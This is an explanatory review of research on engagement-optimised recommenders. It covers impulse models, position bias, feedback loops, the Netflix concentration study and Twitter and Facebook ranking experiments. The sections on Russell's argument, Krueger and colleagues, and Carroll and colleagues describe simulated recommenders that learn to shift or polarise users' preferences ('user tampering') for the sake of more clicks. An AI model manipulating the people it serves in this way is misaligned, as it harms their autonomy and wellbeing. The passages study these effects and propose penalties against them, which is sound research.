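In the second case, impulse plays no part, so p = 0. Suppose the short video has v = 3 and q = 0.5, as before. She watches two items and gets a utility of 4. If the long series has v = 1.5 and q = 0.75, she watches four items and gets a utility of 2. She decides sensibly at every step, given what the site offers her, but engagement is still higher for the option that gives her less utility.

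If neither reason applies, so that no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much utility as they could get. The paper puts a limit on the loss. If p never exceeds 0.05, the value of an item is always within 0.05 of 3, and a visit to the best content lasts two items, the user loses at most 0.36 from a utility of about 4.

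A platform can't observe p, q or v, but it can look for signs of them. Longer visits from fewer people suggest moreish content, so it can count visits as well as measure their length. It can also interrupt people with a reminder to take a break. If many leave as soon as the reminder appears, that is evidence that impulse was keeping them there. Kleinberg and colleagues treat such a reminder as an item with little value and little pull that leaves the user's interest intact. Suppose one item in ten is a break with no value or pull at all. In the table's example with p = 0.75, these breaks shorten visits from 5 items to 4.3, including the breaks, and raise utility from 1 to 1.7. With p = 0, they lower utility slightly, from 4 to 3.8.

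The paper contains no data, so it doesn't show which kind of content any actual platform has. It also assumes that users accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them, which is why utility never falls below zero. Someone who wrongly expects every evening to watch only two videos could get negative utility from her visits for years. The model also treats the user's tastes as fixed, although habit may be a large part of why people watch more than they mean to.

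### Evidence that impulse gets into the rankings

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea with a different impulse, the tendency to favour people from one's own group. Psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. This suggests that an algorithm trained on people's hasty behaviour would be more biased than one trained on the same people's careful behaviour.

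In a laboratory experiment, 981 Americans each chose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. To vary the time pressure, the experiment gave some participants five minutes, a warning that this wasn't long and a clock that counted in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Participants were more likely to choose a film if the stranger's name suggested someone from their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and 3.1 points when they were rushed.

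The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones. The first placed films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 positions higher than the others, and the second placed them about one position higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. Favouritism was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithms still favoured the men's own group, by 1.9 positions after unrushed choices and 3.3 after rushed ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages out much of the noise in individual choices, and that a ranking can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into several positions. A ranking can therefore show a bias that is hard to detect in the clicks, but this doesn't explain why the bias was larger after rushed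 choices, which had shown slightly less favouritism.

The team then audited two of Facebook's algorithms. One ranks friends' posts in the News Feed, which people scroll through quickly. The other ranks friend suggestions, which people consider for longer. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over News Feed posts, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined index.

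For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens with an interviewer, who went through the first 60 items in their News Feed. For each post from a person, the user rated how much they wanted to see it from 1 to 7, and the interviewer recorded the poster's apparent race. With 436 of these users, the interviewer also went through 60 friend suggestions, recording each person's apparent race and asking how familiar the person was to the user.

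| Audit | News Feed: advantage of own group, in positions | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| United States, groups defined by race | 1.19 | No detectable advantage; data rule out more than 0.19 |
| India, Hindus and Muslims, 200 users | 1.11 | About 0.2, not distinguishable from zero; data rule out more than 0.84 |

These figures compare posts that users rated equally. The difference is only about one position in 60, but how much users wanted to see a post didn't change its rank much either. Posts in the least wanted quarter that came from the user's own group ranked about as high as posts in the next quarter up that came from other groups. On average, American users said they wanted to see posts from both kinds of friend about equally.

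The audit fits the theory, but it can't show that haste caused the difference. The two algorithms do different jobs and probably use different data, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of automatic behaviour. Users may also be closer to friends from their own group in ways that a single rating misses, although the result held when the researchers looked only at posts from non-relatives. The study also supports the two-selves model only indirectly, because group bias differs from staying up too late watching short videos.

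Agan and colleagues suggest a correction that compares actions people take almost without thinking with actions that take more thought. Most platforms record both. If posts of a certain kind do much worse on the quick actions than on the slow ones, a platform could estimate how much of the gap comes from haste and adjust the ranking. This would work only if the slower actions are closer to what people want. Writing a reply takes more thought than pressing "like", but many people reply because they dislike a post.

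Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that the bias towards impulse is inherent in predicting behaviour. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less between people, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn more about people's reflexes than about their considered views. This is plausible, and it would explain why more data doesn't solve the problem. But the paper is a conceptual argument with no new measurements. Lerman also attributes political polarisation and eating disorders partly to the same mechanism, a claim that would need much more evidence.

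### A click doesn't show how much someone cares

Engagement can mislead even when users always choose the best option in front of them. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) show why in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, which calls engagement a "crude proxy" for utility.

In their model, the site shows two items on each visit, and the user picks one or leaves. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a great deal to a small share p of users and −1 to everyone else:

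value to a fan = (1 − p)/p

If one user in a hundred is a fan of niche items, and those items are worth 99 to her and an average of −1 to everyone else, their average value over all users is zero. A site that doesn't know who the fans are will therefore expect popular items to do better.

When the site shows two popular items, users choose one of them on about 84 percent of visits. If it replaces one with a niche item, fans of that item choose something on nearly every visit, but everyone else does so on only about 76 percent. Fans are rare, so total engagement falls. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a site that maximises engagement will never show a niche item. The site will then never find out who the fans are, and anyone reading its log could conclude that everyone likes popular items.

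The proposed alternative starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. It keeps showing niche items to users whose choices suggest that they like them, and soon shows everyone else two popular items. On a single visit, the mixed page lowers engagement by 10.6 percent and raises average utility by 29.3 percent. Over many visits, the loss of engagement almost disappears, because the site quickly stops showing niche items to people who don't want them. For a platform that values each visit 1 percent less than the one before, the policy raises utility by 53.4 percent and lowers engagement by 0.12 percent.

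The 53.4 percent depends heavily on how much the fans care. The formula makes niche items more valuable to fans as fans become rarer, and the figure applies when the share of fans is close to zero. If one user in a hundred were a fan and valued niche items at 5, the same reasoning shows that finding all the fans would add less than 2 percent to average utility. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with other distributions of value, in which the site knew less at the start, and again found large losses of utility from showing only popular items. The loss arises because a click log counts two people who click on the same video equally, even if one is mildly curious and the other has been looking for it for years. That problem is general, but the size of the loss on a real platform is an open question.

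### Adding a theory of utility to the clicks

Economists typically measure how much people care about outcomes by looking at their choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices between gambles obey certain rules of consistency, we can assign a number u to each outcome so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average u. Unlike a ranking, these numbers measure how large one gain is to her compared with another.

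*IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) describes a recommender that learns such a utility function from the order in which a user clicks. It is meant for products with uncertain results, such as shares or insurance. The system treats each item the user clicks as preferred to the next one she clicks, and the last as preferred to everything she ignores. After each page, it makes the smallest change to its estimate of u that fits these comparisons.

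Suppose (with invented returns) that an investor clicks on a share that returns 5 percent for certain before one that is equally likely to lose 10 percent or gain 25 percent. The second has a higher average return, 7.5 percent, so the click is a sign of caution:

u(5%) ≥ ½u(−10%) + ½u(25%)

The system can use what it learns from this to score a share she has never seen, because u describes her attitude to gains and losses rather than to particular shares. It can also keep using u when a share becomes riskier.

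Wei and Liu tested the method on a simulated cautious investor choosing among 463 American shares, eight at a time. After 580 pages, the system's top eight were out of place by a total of about 7 positions from the investor's true ranking. The total was 117 for a standard rule that balances average return against variance. When the researchers randomly altered half of the click sequences, the system's total rose only to 18.

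These results are good, but the task was designed so that clicks follow the investor's real utility. The disturbances were random slips, such as a missed share or two clicks in the wrong order, which tend to cancel out. An impulse doesn't cancel out, because it pushes clicks in the same direction every time. If a real investor always clicked first on whichever company had been in the news, the method would treat that as her preference and fit a utility function to it. The theory makes the meaning of a click more precise, but it still assumes that clicks reflect preferences, and the experiment doesn't test that assumption.

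### What it takes to steer the system

A user who knows that the system learns from her clicks can try to change what it recommends by refusing things she would otherwise have watched. Shirali works out when this is worth doing. In his model, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Some users get more out of a rewarding item b but stay longer with a tempting item a. Others prefer item a, and at the start the system can't distinguish the two kinds of user. Because the system is designed to favour long sessions, it will show item a to a user of the first kind unless she changes her behaviour.

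To change this, she has to turn a down, which means giving up the smaller reward r(a) now for the sake of the larger reward r(b) later. When the other users' behaviour pulls the system strongly towards a, this pays only if she looks far enough ahead:

number of steps she looks ahead > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

If b is worth 10 to her and a is worth 5, she needs to look more than two steps ahead. If a is worth 8, she needs to look more than five steps ahead, and if it is worth 9, more than ten. Steering therefore takes the most patience when the tempting item is nearly as good as the rewarding one. A less patient user will accept the tempting item every time, and her log will be identical to that of someone who prefers it.

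This becomes easier if the user has a low-effort way to object. Suppose the site adds a button that takes a little effort, c, to press and gives her no direct benefit, and the system can detect when she presses it. She can now show what she wants without turning down everything tempting. If she stays twice as long with a as with b, the rewards are 8 and 10, and c is 1, the number of steps falls from 5 to 3.5. A "not interested" button could serve this purpose if the system responds to it.

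Shirali's results are theoretical. The model assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system fully accounts for their strategies, and neither assumption will hold completely in practice. It also leaves out creators, who might respond to what users turn down. But if people do click strategically, as some evidence cited by Shirali suggests, their clicks are harder to interpret. If a user skips a video she would have enjoyed, to keep similar ones off her page, a naive system will infer that she dislikes it.

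### The case for trusting behaviour

Behaviour still has large advantages as evidence. It is far more plentiful than survey answers, as YouTube found, and it requires viewers to give up time. Someone who watches a documentary for an hour has given up more than someone who only says she loves documentaries.

Stated preferences have biases too. People may describe the person they would like to be, as Netflix's viewers perhaps did when they gave five stars to serious films but watched comedies. The Facebook audit has the same weakness. Users may have given generous ratings to posts by friends of another race to avoid seeming prejudiced, which would make the feed look more biased than it was.

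Agan and colleagues reply that none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed the study was about race, which is a good answer. They also argue that the same embarrassment should have affected the ratings of friend suggestions, where they found no bias. That argument is weaker, because the interviewers asked how familiar the suggested people were, and few users would be embarrassed to say they didn't recognise someone.

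There is also a moral objection to calling a choice mistaken, because someone has to decide which of a person's preferences are the real ones. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, and Agan and colleagues concede that there is "no way to definitively know" anyone's true preferences. A nurse who watches cat videos after a night shift may say in a survey that she wastes too much time, but she may need the rest. If the platform replaced the videos with lectures for her own good, she could reasonably call that paternalism. But ranking by engagement also favours one set of preferences, usually the impulsive ones, and people rarely get to choose which set a platform favours.

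Platforms can partly avoid this dispute by looking at the choices people make about their own viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many users voluntarily add break reminders to their feeds. If that number rises as the platform pushes engagement up, the extra engagement is probably unwelcome, and the company can learn this without deciding what users ought to like. Adding a reminder is behaviour too, so the dispute is partly about which behaviours to trust, and value-faithfulness is an attempt to answer that question with numbers. These choices can also conflict. If someone sets a limit on Sunday and overrides it on Wednesday, the platform still has to decide which choice to follow.

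## What happens when the system learns from data it helped to create?

A recommender learns from how people responded to its earlier choices, and uses what it learns to choose what they see next. This feedback loop can mislead the system even if every click reflects what the user wants, because a video gets few clicks when it is placed where hardly anyone looks.

### Clicks that come from the position

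People click more on items near the top of a page. Those items often suit them better, but their placement alone also attracts clicks. These extra clicks are called position bias.

Suppose two videos are equally appealing, so that 10 percent of the people who see either video click on it (the numbers are invented). Everyone who opens the page sees the top slot, but only half look as far as the second. Over 1,000 page loads, video A in the top slot gets 100 clicks and video B below it gets 50. The log contains 1,000 impressions of each, so the click-through rates are 10 percent and 5 percent.

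A model that ignores position will learn exactly those figures, so the site will put A on top again and the next day's log will match the predictions. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the model more confident in its mistake. The mistake can also keep a worse video on top. If 15 percent of the people who saw B would click on it, its click-through rate in the second slot would be 7.5 percent, still below A's 10 percent, so B would stay second despite being the better video.

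The repair is to divide by the chance of being seen:

click probability if seen = clicks / (impressions × chance of being seen)

For B, this gives 50 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 10 percent, the same as for A. If B were the better video, the result might be 75 / 500 = 15 percent, and B would move to the top. Engineers call this method inverse propensity scoring. The propensity is the chance that a user sees the item.

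The log doesn't record who looked at the second slot, so the platform has to estimate the chance that a visitor did. It can do this by swapping the two videos for some randomly chosen visitors. If A gets clicks on 10 percent of impressions at the top and 5 percent in the second slot, the lower position halves its clicks. But random swaps give some people a worse page, and the correction becomes less reliable further down the page. Where only one visitor in 50 sees an item, each click counts as 50, so a single accidental tap looks like strong interest. The method also can't help a video that the site never shows, because its chance of being seen is zero.

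### YouTube's separate bias component

YouTube's 2019 ranker learned the effect of position from ordinary logs, without random swaps. Zhao and colleagues added a small network beside the main one. It received only the video's position and the type of device, since position matters more on some devices than on others. The model added the outputs of the two networks before converting the total into a probability:

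z = z_main(user, video, context) + z_bias(position, device)

In the example, a click probability of 10 percent corresponds to z = −2.20 and a probability of 5 percent to z = −2.94. The model can fit both by giving the two videos the same main score of −2.20 and the second slot a bias of roughly −0.7. Halving any small probability lowers z by about 0.7, so the same bias works for other videos too. When the system ranks new candidates, it leaves out the position and relies on the main network. To prepare the model for this, the engineers hid the position in 10 percent of the training examples.

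This works only if similar videos appear in different slots. If A had always been on top and B always second, the data would fit equally well with B being less appealing. On YouTube, the same video appears in different slots for different people, which helps to separate the effect of appeal from that of position. But an earlier version of the ranker chose those slots, so good videos and high slots still tend to go together, and the model may attribute some of a video's appeal to its position, or some of the position's effect to the video.

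In live tests, the separate network raised YouTube's engagement measure by 0.24 percent. Giving the position to the main network as an extra feature lowered it by 0.07 percent, and training the main network to carry no information about position raised it by 0.01 percent. The gain is small, but neither alternative came close to it, so adding position as a feature isn't enough. Karra Taniskidou, Zhao and Murray, in *Nudging neural click prediction models to pay attention to position*, used synthetic data to show how hard it is to control for position in neural networks. Their remedy encourages the network to use position to explain as much of the data as possible. That should weaken the loop, though it could also attribute clicks to position when they were due to the quality of the video.

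### Viewing habits that become too similar

Position bias distorts the comparison between two videos on a page. Retraining a system many times on data it helped to create might also change how much variety people watch. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) tested this with simulated communities of 100 users whose tastes never changed.

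In each round, new items arrived and each user chose one item. She multiplied how much she expected to value each item by a factor for its position in the list, and picked the item with the highest result. The factor for position n was n to the power −0.8, so she would choose the second item over the first only if she expected to value it at least 1.74 times as much. Some systems trained once, halfway through, while others trained after every round on everything that users had chosen so far.

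Chaney and colleagues measured how similar two users' viewing was by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten videos and four are the same, they have watched 16 different videos between them, and the measure is 4/16 = 0.25. Some similarity is desirable, because people with the same tastes should watch many of the same things. So the researchers compared each system with an ideal one that had full information about every user's tastes.

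After a single round of training, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal system, but the difference then faded. With repeated training, the difference kept growing, while users got no more value from what they watched. Recommending whatever was popular made the whole community most alike, but systems based on item content, friends' choices or matrix factorisation also made users more alike than their tastes justified. Users who got less value from the recommendations tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour, which suggests that people with unusual tastes lose most.

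The mechanism is plausible, since a system that counts its own influence as demand will recommend the same things again. But users in the simulation already knew, on average, 98 percent of an item's value to them before choosing it, so a recommender could rarely introduce them to something they would not have expected to like. On a real site, such discoveries might offset the harm. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues also found that reweighting the training data, much as in the correction for position, could give users more value and make them less alike.

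### Why an accurate model can make the loop faster

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, show that better predictions alone do not cure the problem when people's tastes respond to what they see. They separate two effects that many people confuse. They define an echo chamber as the strengthening or weakening of someone's interest through repeated exposure, and a filter bubble as the limited selection the system shows.

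In their simulation, a user has an interest μ in each item, which can be any number, positive or negative. Her chance of clicking is 1/(1 + exp(−μ)), and her interest then moves by a small step δ:

after a click: μ ← μ + δ

after no click: μ ← μ − δ

If her interest is 0.2, she clicks 55 percent of the time, so with δ = 0.01 each showing raises her interest by 0.001 on average. Once it reaches 1, she clicks 73 percent of the time and each showing raises it by 0.0046 on average. If her interest starts at −0.2 instead, it falls at the same pace as it would rise from 0.2. A mild like or dislike therefore becomes a strong one if the site keeps showing the item.

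A recommender that knows a user's interests perfectly and always shows their five favourite items will strengthen those interests faster than one that makes mistakes, because it shows what they are most likely to click. In the simulation, tastes became extreme fastest under systems with perfect knowledge, more slowly under two standard algorithms that had to learn by trial and error, and slowest under random recommendation. Occasional random choices don't necessarily slow this process, since they can help the system find the items that attract the user most.

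A steady supply of new items does help in this model. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the site can limit how often it shows each item, and no interest has to grow without end. YouTube constantly receives new uploads, but Jiang and colleagues also let an "item" stand for a whole category. A viewer may still see a hundred different conspiracy videos on the same theme.

The results depend on how a click changes interest. The simulation drew these changes at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song. For those items, the model's rule pulls interest back towards zero, because high interest leads to clicks and each click reduces it. This contradicts Jiang and colleagues' statement that interest in every item goes to an extreme. Whether interest does so in a real system therefore depends on how common boredom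 is compared with growing enthusiasm, which we can't learn from the model.

### Netflix's experiment on the concentration of viewing

The best field evidence suggests that improvements to one mature system broadened what people watch, although these models suggest that recommendations could narrow it. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start. The other got every improvement Netflix released during the experiment, including new model designs, new features and changes to how much each user action counted in training.

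They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the titles' shares of viewing. If four titles each have a quarter, the index is 0.25. If one has 70 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 0.52.

| Outcome | Effect of the updated recommender |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays | −1.2% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
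| Plays | +0.62% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

Recommendations and plays shifted from the most popular 5 percent of titles, nearly all to the rest of the more popular half. The less popular half hardly gained. The number of different titles played rose faster than the number of plays, so the increase in variety was not just a result of people watching more.

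Aridor and colleagues explain this with a recommender that suggests hits when it is unsure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 100 subscribers, 40 would most enjoy a hit, 40 a moderately popular series and 20 an obscure film. The system recognises half of the people who would prefer the series and a tenth of those who would prefer the film, and shows everyone else the hit. The hit then gets 78 of the 100 recommendations, although only 40 people like it best. If the system improves enough to recognise 60 percent of the series' fans and 12 percent of the film's, the series gains four recommendations and the film gains less than one, because the film has few fans and there is too little data to identify them.

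The experiment is much stronger evidence than a simulation because it randomly assigned real people, and the effects on engagement held steady or grew over the two months. All the researchers worked at Netflix, and they report that none of the changes aimed to promote moderately popular titles. The result doesn't contradict Chaney and colleagues, because the experiment compared a newer recommender with an older one, and both groups were subject to the feedback loop. The newer system could spread viewing more widely than the older one even if both made people's viewing more alike than an ideal system would. Netflix also has a far smaller catalogue than YouTube and earns its money from subscriptions, so the result may not apply to an endless feed of short videos.

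### Russell's argument that the system will change its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm that maximises clicks can do better by changing people to make their clicks easier to predict than by learning what they like and showing it to them. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, which would reward the algorithm for making users more extreme, even though nobody at the company wants that and the algorithm has no concept of politics.

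The argument needs three premises:

- Recommendations can change what people prefer.
- People with some preferences produce more clicks than people with others.
- The system optimises over a long enough period to gain from moving people towards those preferences.

There is good reason to believe that recommendations can change people's preferences, at least a little. Such a change is called an induced preference shift. Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al. (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, cite research on anchoring, in which a recommender's suggestion pulls people's judgements towards it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, cite evidence that people find a false news story more believable if they have seen it before. Advertisers and teachers also rely on exposure to change tastes.

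Some preferences plausibly also produce more clicks. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a site may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Making a user more predictable helps a site that wants clicks only if it can then predict what she *will* click on. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. The link between extreme views and predictable clicks is plausible, but it is a claim about people and needs its own evidence.

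### How far ahead does the system look?

The premise about the time horizon is the weakest, because the click models described so far don't plan. They are trained only to predict the next click, so training never rewards them for changing what the user will do next month.

Reinforcement learning can make a system take later rewards into account. It adjusts the system's choices to increase total reward over time, usually multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ ranges from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a site can show our tennis fan either tennis videos, which she clicks on 10 percent of the time, or angry videos about sports politics, which she clicks on only 6 percent of the time at first. After 20 of the angry videos, she has become absorbed in the subject, and from then on she clicks on 15 percent of them.

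| Discount factor γ | Discounted clicks from tennis | Discounted clicks from sports politics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next click counts) | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 10.0 | 13.4 |

The site does best by showing tennis when γ is 0 or 0.9, but by changing her preferences when γ is 0.99. The system can learn this without any concept of her preferences, because it only needs to find that certain early recommendations precede more clicks later.

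YouTube uses reinforcement learning. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues described a version for candidate generation, and the Learned Ranking Function now applies it to ranking, with long-term satisfaction as the target. But reinforcement learning doesn't always have a long horizon. With a discount factor (γ) of 0, it considers only the immediate reward, as a click model does. A system with a long horizon must also separate the benefit of a slow change in one person from everything else that affects her clicks. If the change takes months and the system adds up rewards over a day, it has almost no evidence of that benefit to learn from.

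A short horizon doesn't guarantee that people stay the same, either. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that showed each user her current favourites still drove interests to extremes, even though it didn't plan ahead. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change people that Russell describes, but a system can still change them as a side effect.

### Selection can reward a shift that nobody planned

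An incentive can also enter from outside the model. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends partly on what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that counts only the present reward should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 each round, whereas always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation here represents any action that improves later rounds by changing the world, as a recommender might do by changing its users.

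Learners trained only on the present reward almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their settings. With large populations, cooperation often became dominant. None of the learners was trained on future rewards, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the procedure copied them.

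They found a similar pattern in a simulated news site built so that seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. The learners' only task was to predict clicks accurately. With selection among 20 learners, accuracy improved faster, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster because some kinds of people stopped coming. These effects appeared only when the learners were right more than 60 percent of the time, which suggests that weak models can't improve their accuracy by changing the users.

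A/B tests can also favour models that change users' preferences. Suppose a company tests two click models for a month, and one happens to make its users keener on a kind of video that draws many clicks. Engagement will be higher with that model by the end of the month, so the company will keep it. After years of such tests, the company's system could be good at shifting preferences, even though each model predicts only the next click and no engineer intended this.

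Krueger and colleagues tested an automated procedure, not A/B tests, so extending their result from the game to companies is an inference. The effect should be weaker in A/B tests for two reasons. A company compares a few versions at a time, while population-based training repeatedly copied the learners' internal numbers. A test can also favour only shifts that improve its results before it ends, so a two-week test can't favour a change that takes a year. Long-running tests are better at detecting lasting harm to users, but they also give slow shifts more time to improve the results.

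Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's actions went to the next learner. The equivalent in an A/B test would be to reassign users to different versions every day. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site, so it is not a reliable fix.

### Simulated users who change

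In simulations of reinforcement learning where all three of Russell's premises hold, the incentive affects what the system learns. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh simulated a recommender of political content and found that it consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because this made its later recommendations succeed more reliably. They call this "user tampering".

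Carroll and colleagues compared a system that planned ahead with one that considered only the next choice. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and all users started at around 130 degrees. Users with tastes in two other regions of the circle chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users' tastes also drifted towards the content they expected to see. Over time, the system that planned ahead moved users strongly into one region, while the short-sighted system moved them there much less.

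The researchers then valued each user's choices in three ways: by her tastes at the time, by her original tastes, and by the tastes she would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | By her tastes at the time | By her original tastes | By her tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
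| Planning ahead, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31 percent, but judged by users' initial preferences, their choices had slightly negative value. Measured by engagement, this would still be a clear success, because engagement always reflects users' latest preferences.

The penalised system in the last row avoided most of the shift. Its engagement score of 5.28 is 30 percent below 7.49 and about 8 percent below the short-sighted system's score. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would describe a 30 percent drop that way. The penalised system's high scores in the other two columns are unsurprising, since the researchers trained it to raise them.

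To apply the method to real users, a company would have to estimate preferences it can't observe. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on the simulated users' past choices and used it to forecast how their tastes would change under a new recommender. The model ranked the systems in the right order but understated the damage. For the unpenalised planner in the table, it estimated a total of 8.91 across the three measures, when the true total was 6.33. A company that relied on such forecasts could think the systems that most need checking are safer than they are.

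Designers also have to decide which induced preference shifts to prevent, since some may be welcome. Someone who discovers chess through a recommendation and comes to love it may be grateful. Carroll and colleagues want to let people's tastes change, so they treat the shifts that would happen under random recommendations as safe and flag large departures from them. This is a cautious rule for deciding what to investigate, but it would flag the chess player's shift too. What she prefers on reflection would be a better guide, but that may also have changed.

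These simulations show that if the argument's premises hold, a system can learn to change its users without being told to. They don't show that the premises hold on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and that real users are more complex.

### What researchers have observed in real users

In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders shift preferences in undesirable or manipulative ways in practice. This is hard to measure from logs, because several processes can produce the same pattern. If our tennis fan watches more and more sports politics, the system may have changed her taste or found an interest she already had. Her taste may also have changed because of something outside the site, such as a scandal in the news. And if the average user of a site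 becomes more extreme, the moderate users may have left. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from a change in anyone's interests, but both would look the same in a platform's averages.

Older observational studies run into this difficulty. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis by Nguyen and colleagues (2014) of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, which found that both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less varied over time. A feedback loop would produce this narrowing, but people's tastes also narrow on their own. Jiang and colleagues also cite a Facebook study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), which found that users' own choices did more than the algorithm to limit the political views they saw. This counts against blaming the algorithm for most of the effect, but the two influences can't be fully separated, because the algorithm learns from users' choices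 and those choices depend on what it showed them before.

The Netflix experiment avoids most of these problems by assigning people at random, and it found more varied viewing under the better recommender. But it measured what people watched while their recommendations differed, not whether their tastes had changed. To detect an induced preference shift, Netflix would have to give both groups the same recommender afterwards and see whether they still chose differently. The field evidence up to 2026 is solid for position bias, which YouTube has measured and partly corrected, and encouraging on variety at one company. The direct evidence for Russell's claim that optimising clicks makes people more predictable still comes from simulated users.

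## What have experiments found about the effects on users?

To learn how engagement ranking affects people, many researchers compare it with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows and makes no predictions about the user. Others change one thing in a platform's own ranking, or record what people watch and how they reached it.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

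*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two lists of tweets for each of 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. One list held the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking had picked for the user. The other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

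The researchers measured the differences in units of standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of the ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 SD would put the average engagement-ranked tweet above about 69 percent of the chronological ones.

| Users' answers | Engagement ranking compared with chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
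| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards a political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about her political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users liked the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the political ones less than the political tweets in the chronological list. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. The engagement-ranked tweets made readers feel happier, but also sadder, more anxious and, above all, angrier. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms keep the rankings that bring people back.

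The researchers then built a third list for each user from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the top ten. This stated-preference list contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement list. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both lists, and the lists didn't differ significantly in how they made users feel about either side.

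Group bias in a feed may not come only from impulse. In the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, engagement ranking favoured users' own racial or religious group more than their considered ratings did. With political groups, by contrast, the considered ratings favoured the user's own side. People may want to read their own side's attacks on the other. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the list became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

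The engagement ranking had chosen about half of the 20 tweets, so ranking by stated preference could probably work better on a platform with thousands of candidates than it did in this test. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. A language model that rated the tweets' content gave similar results, so the main findings are probably not due to the readers' own politics biasing their ratings.

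### Switching the algorithm off at Facebook and Instagram

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for effects that might outlast a user's feelings after reading one tweet. During the 2020 American election, they worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed, and compared them with users who kept the algorithm. The researchers surveyed people's attitudes at various points between two weeks and three months after the change.

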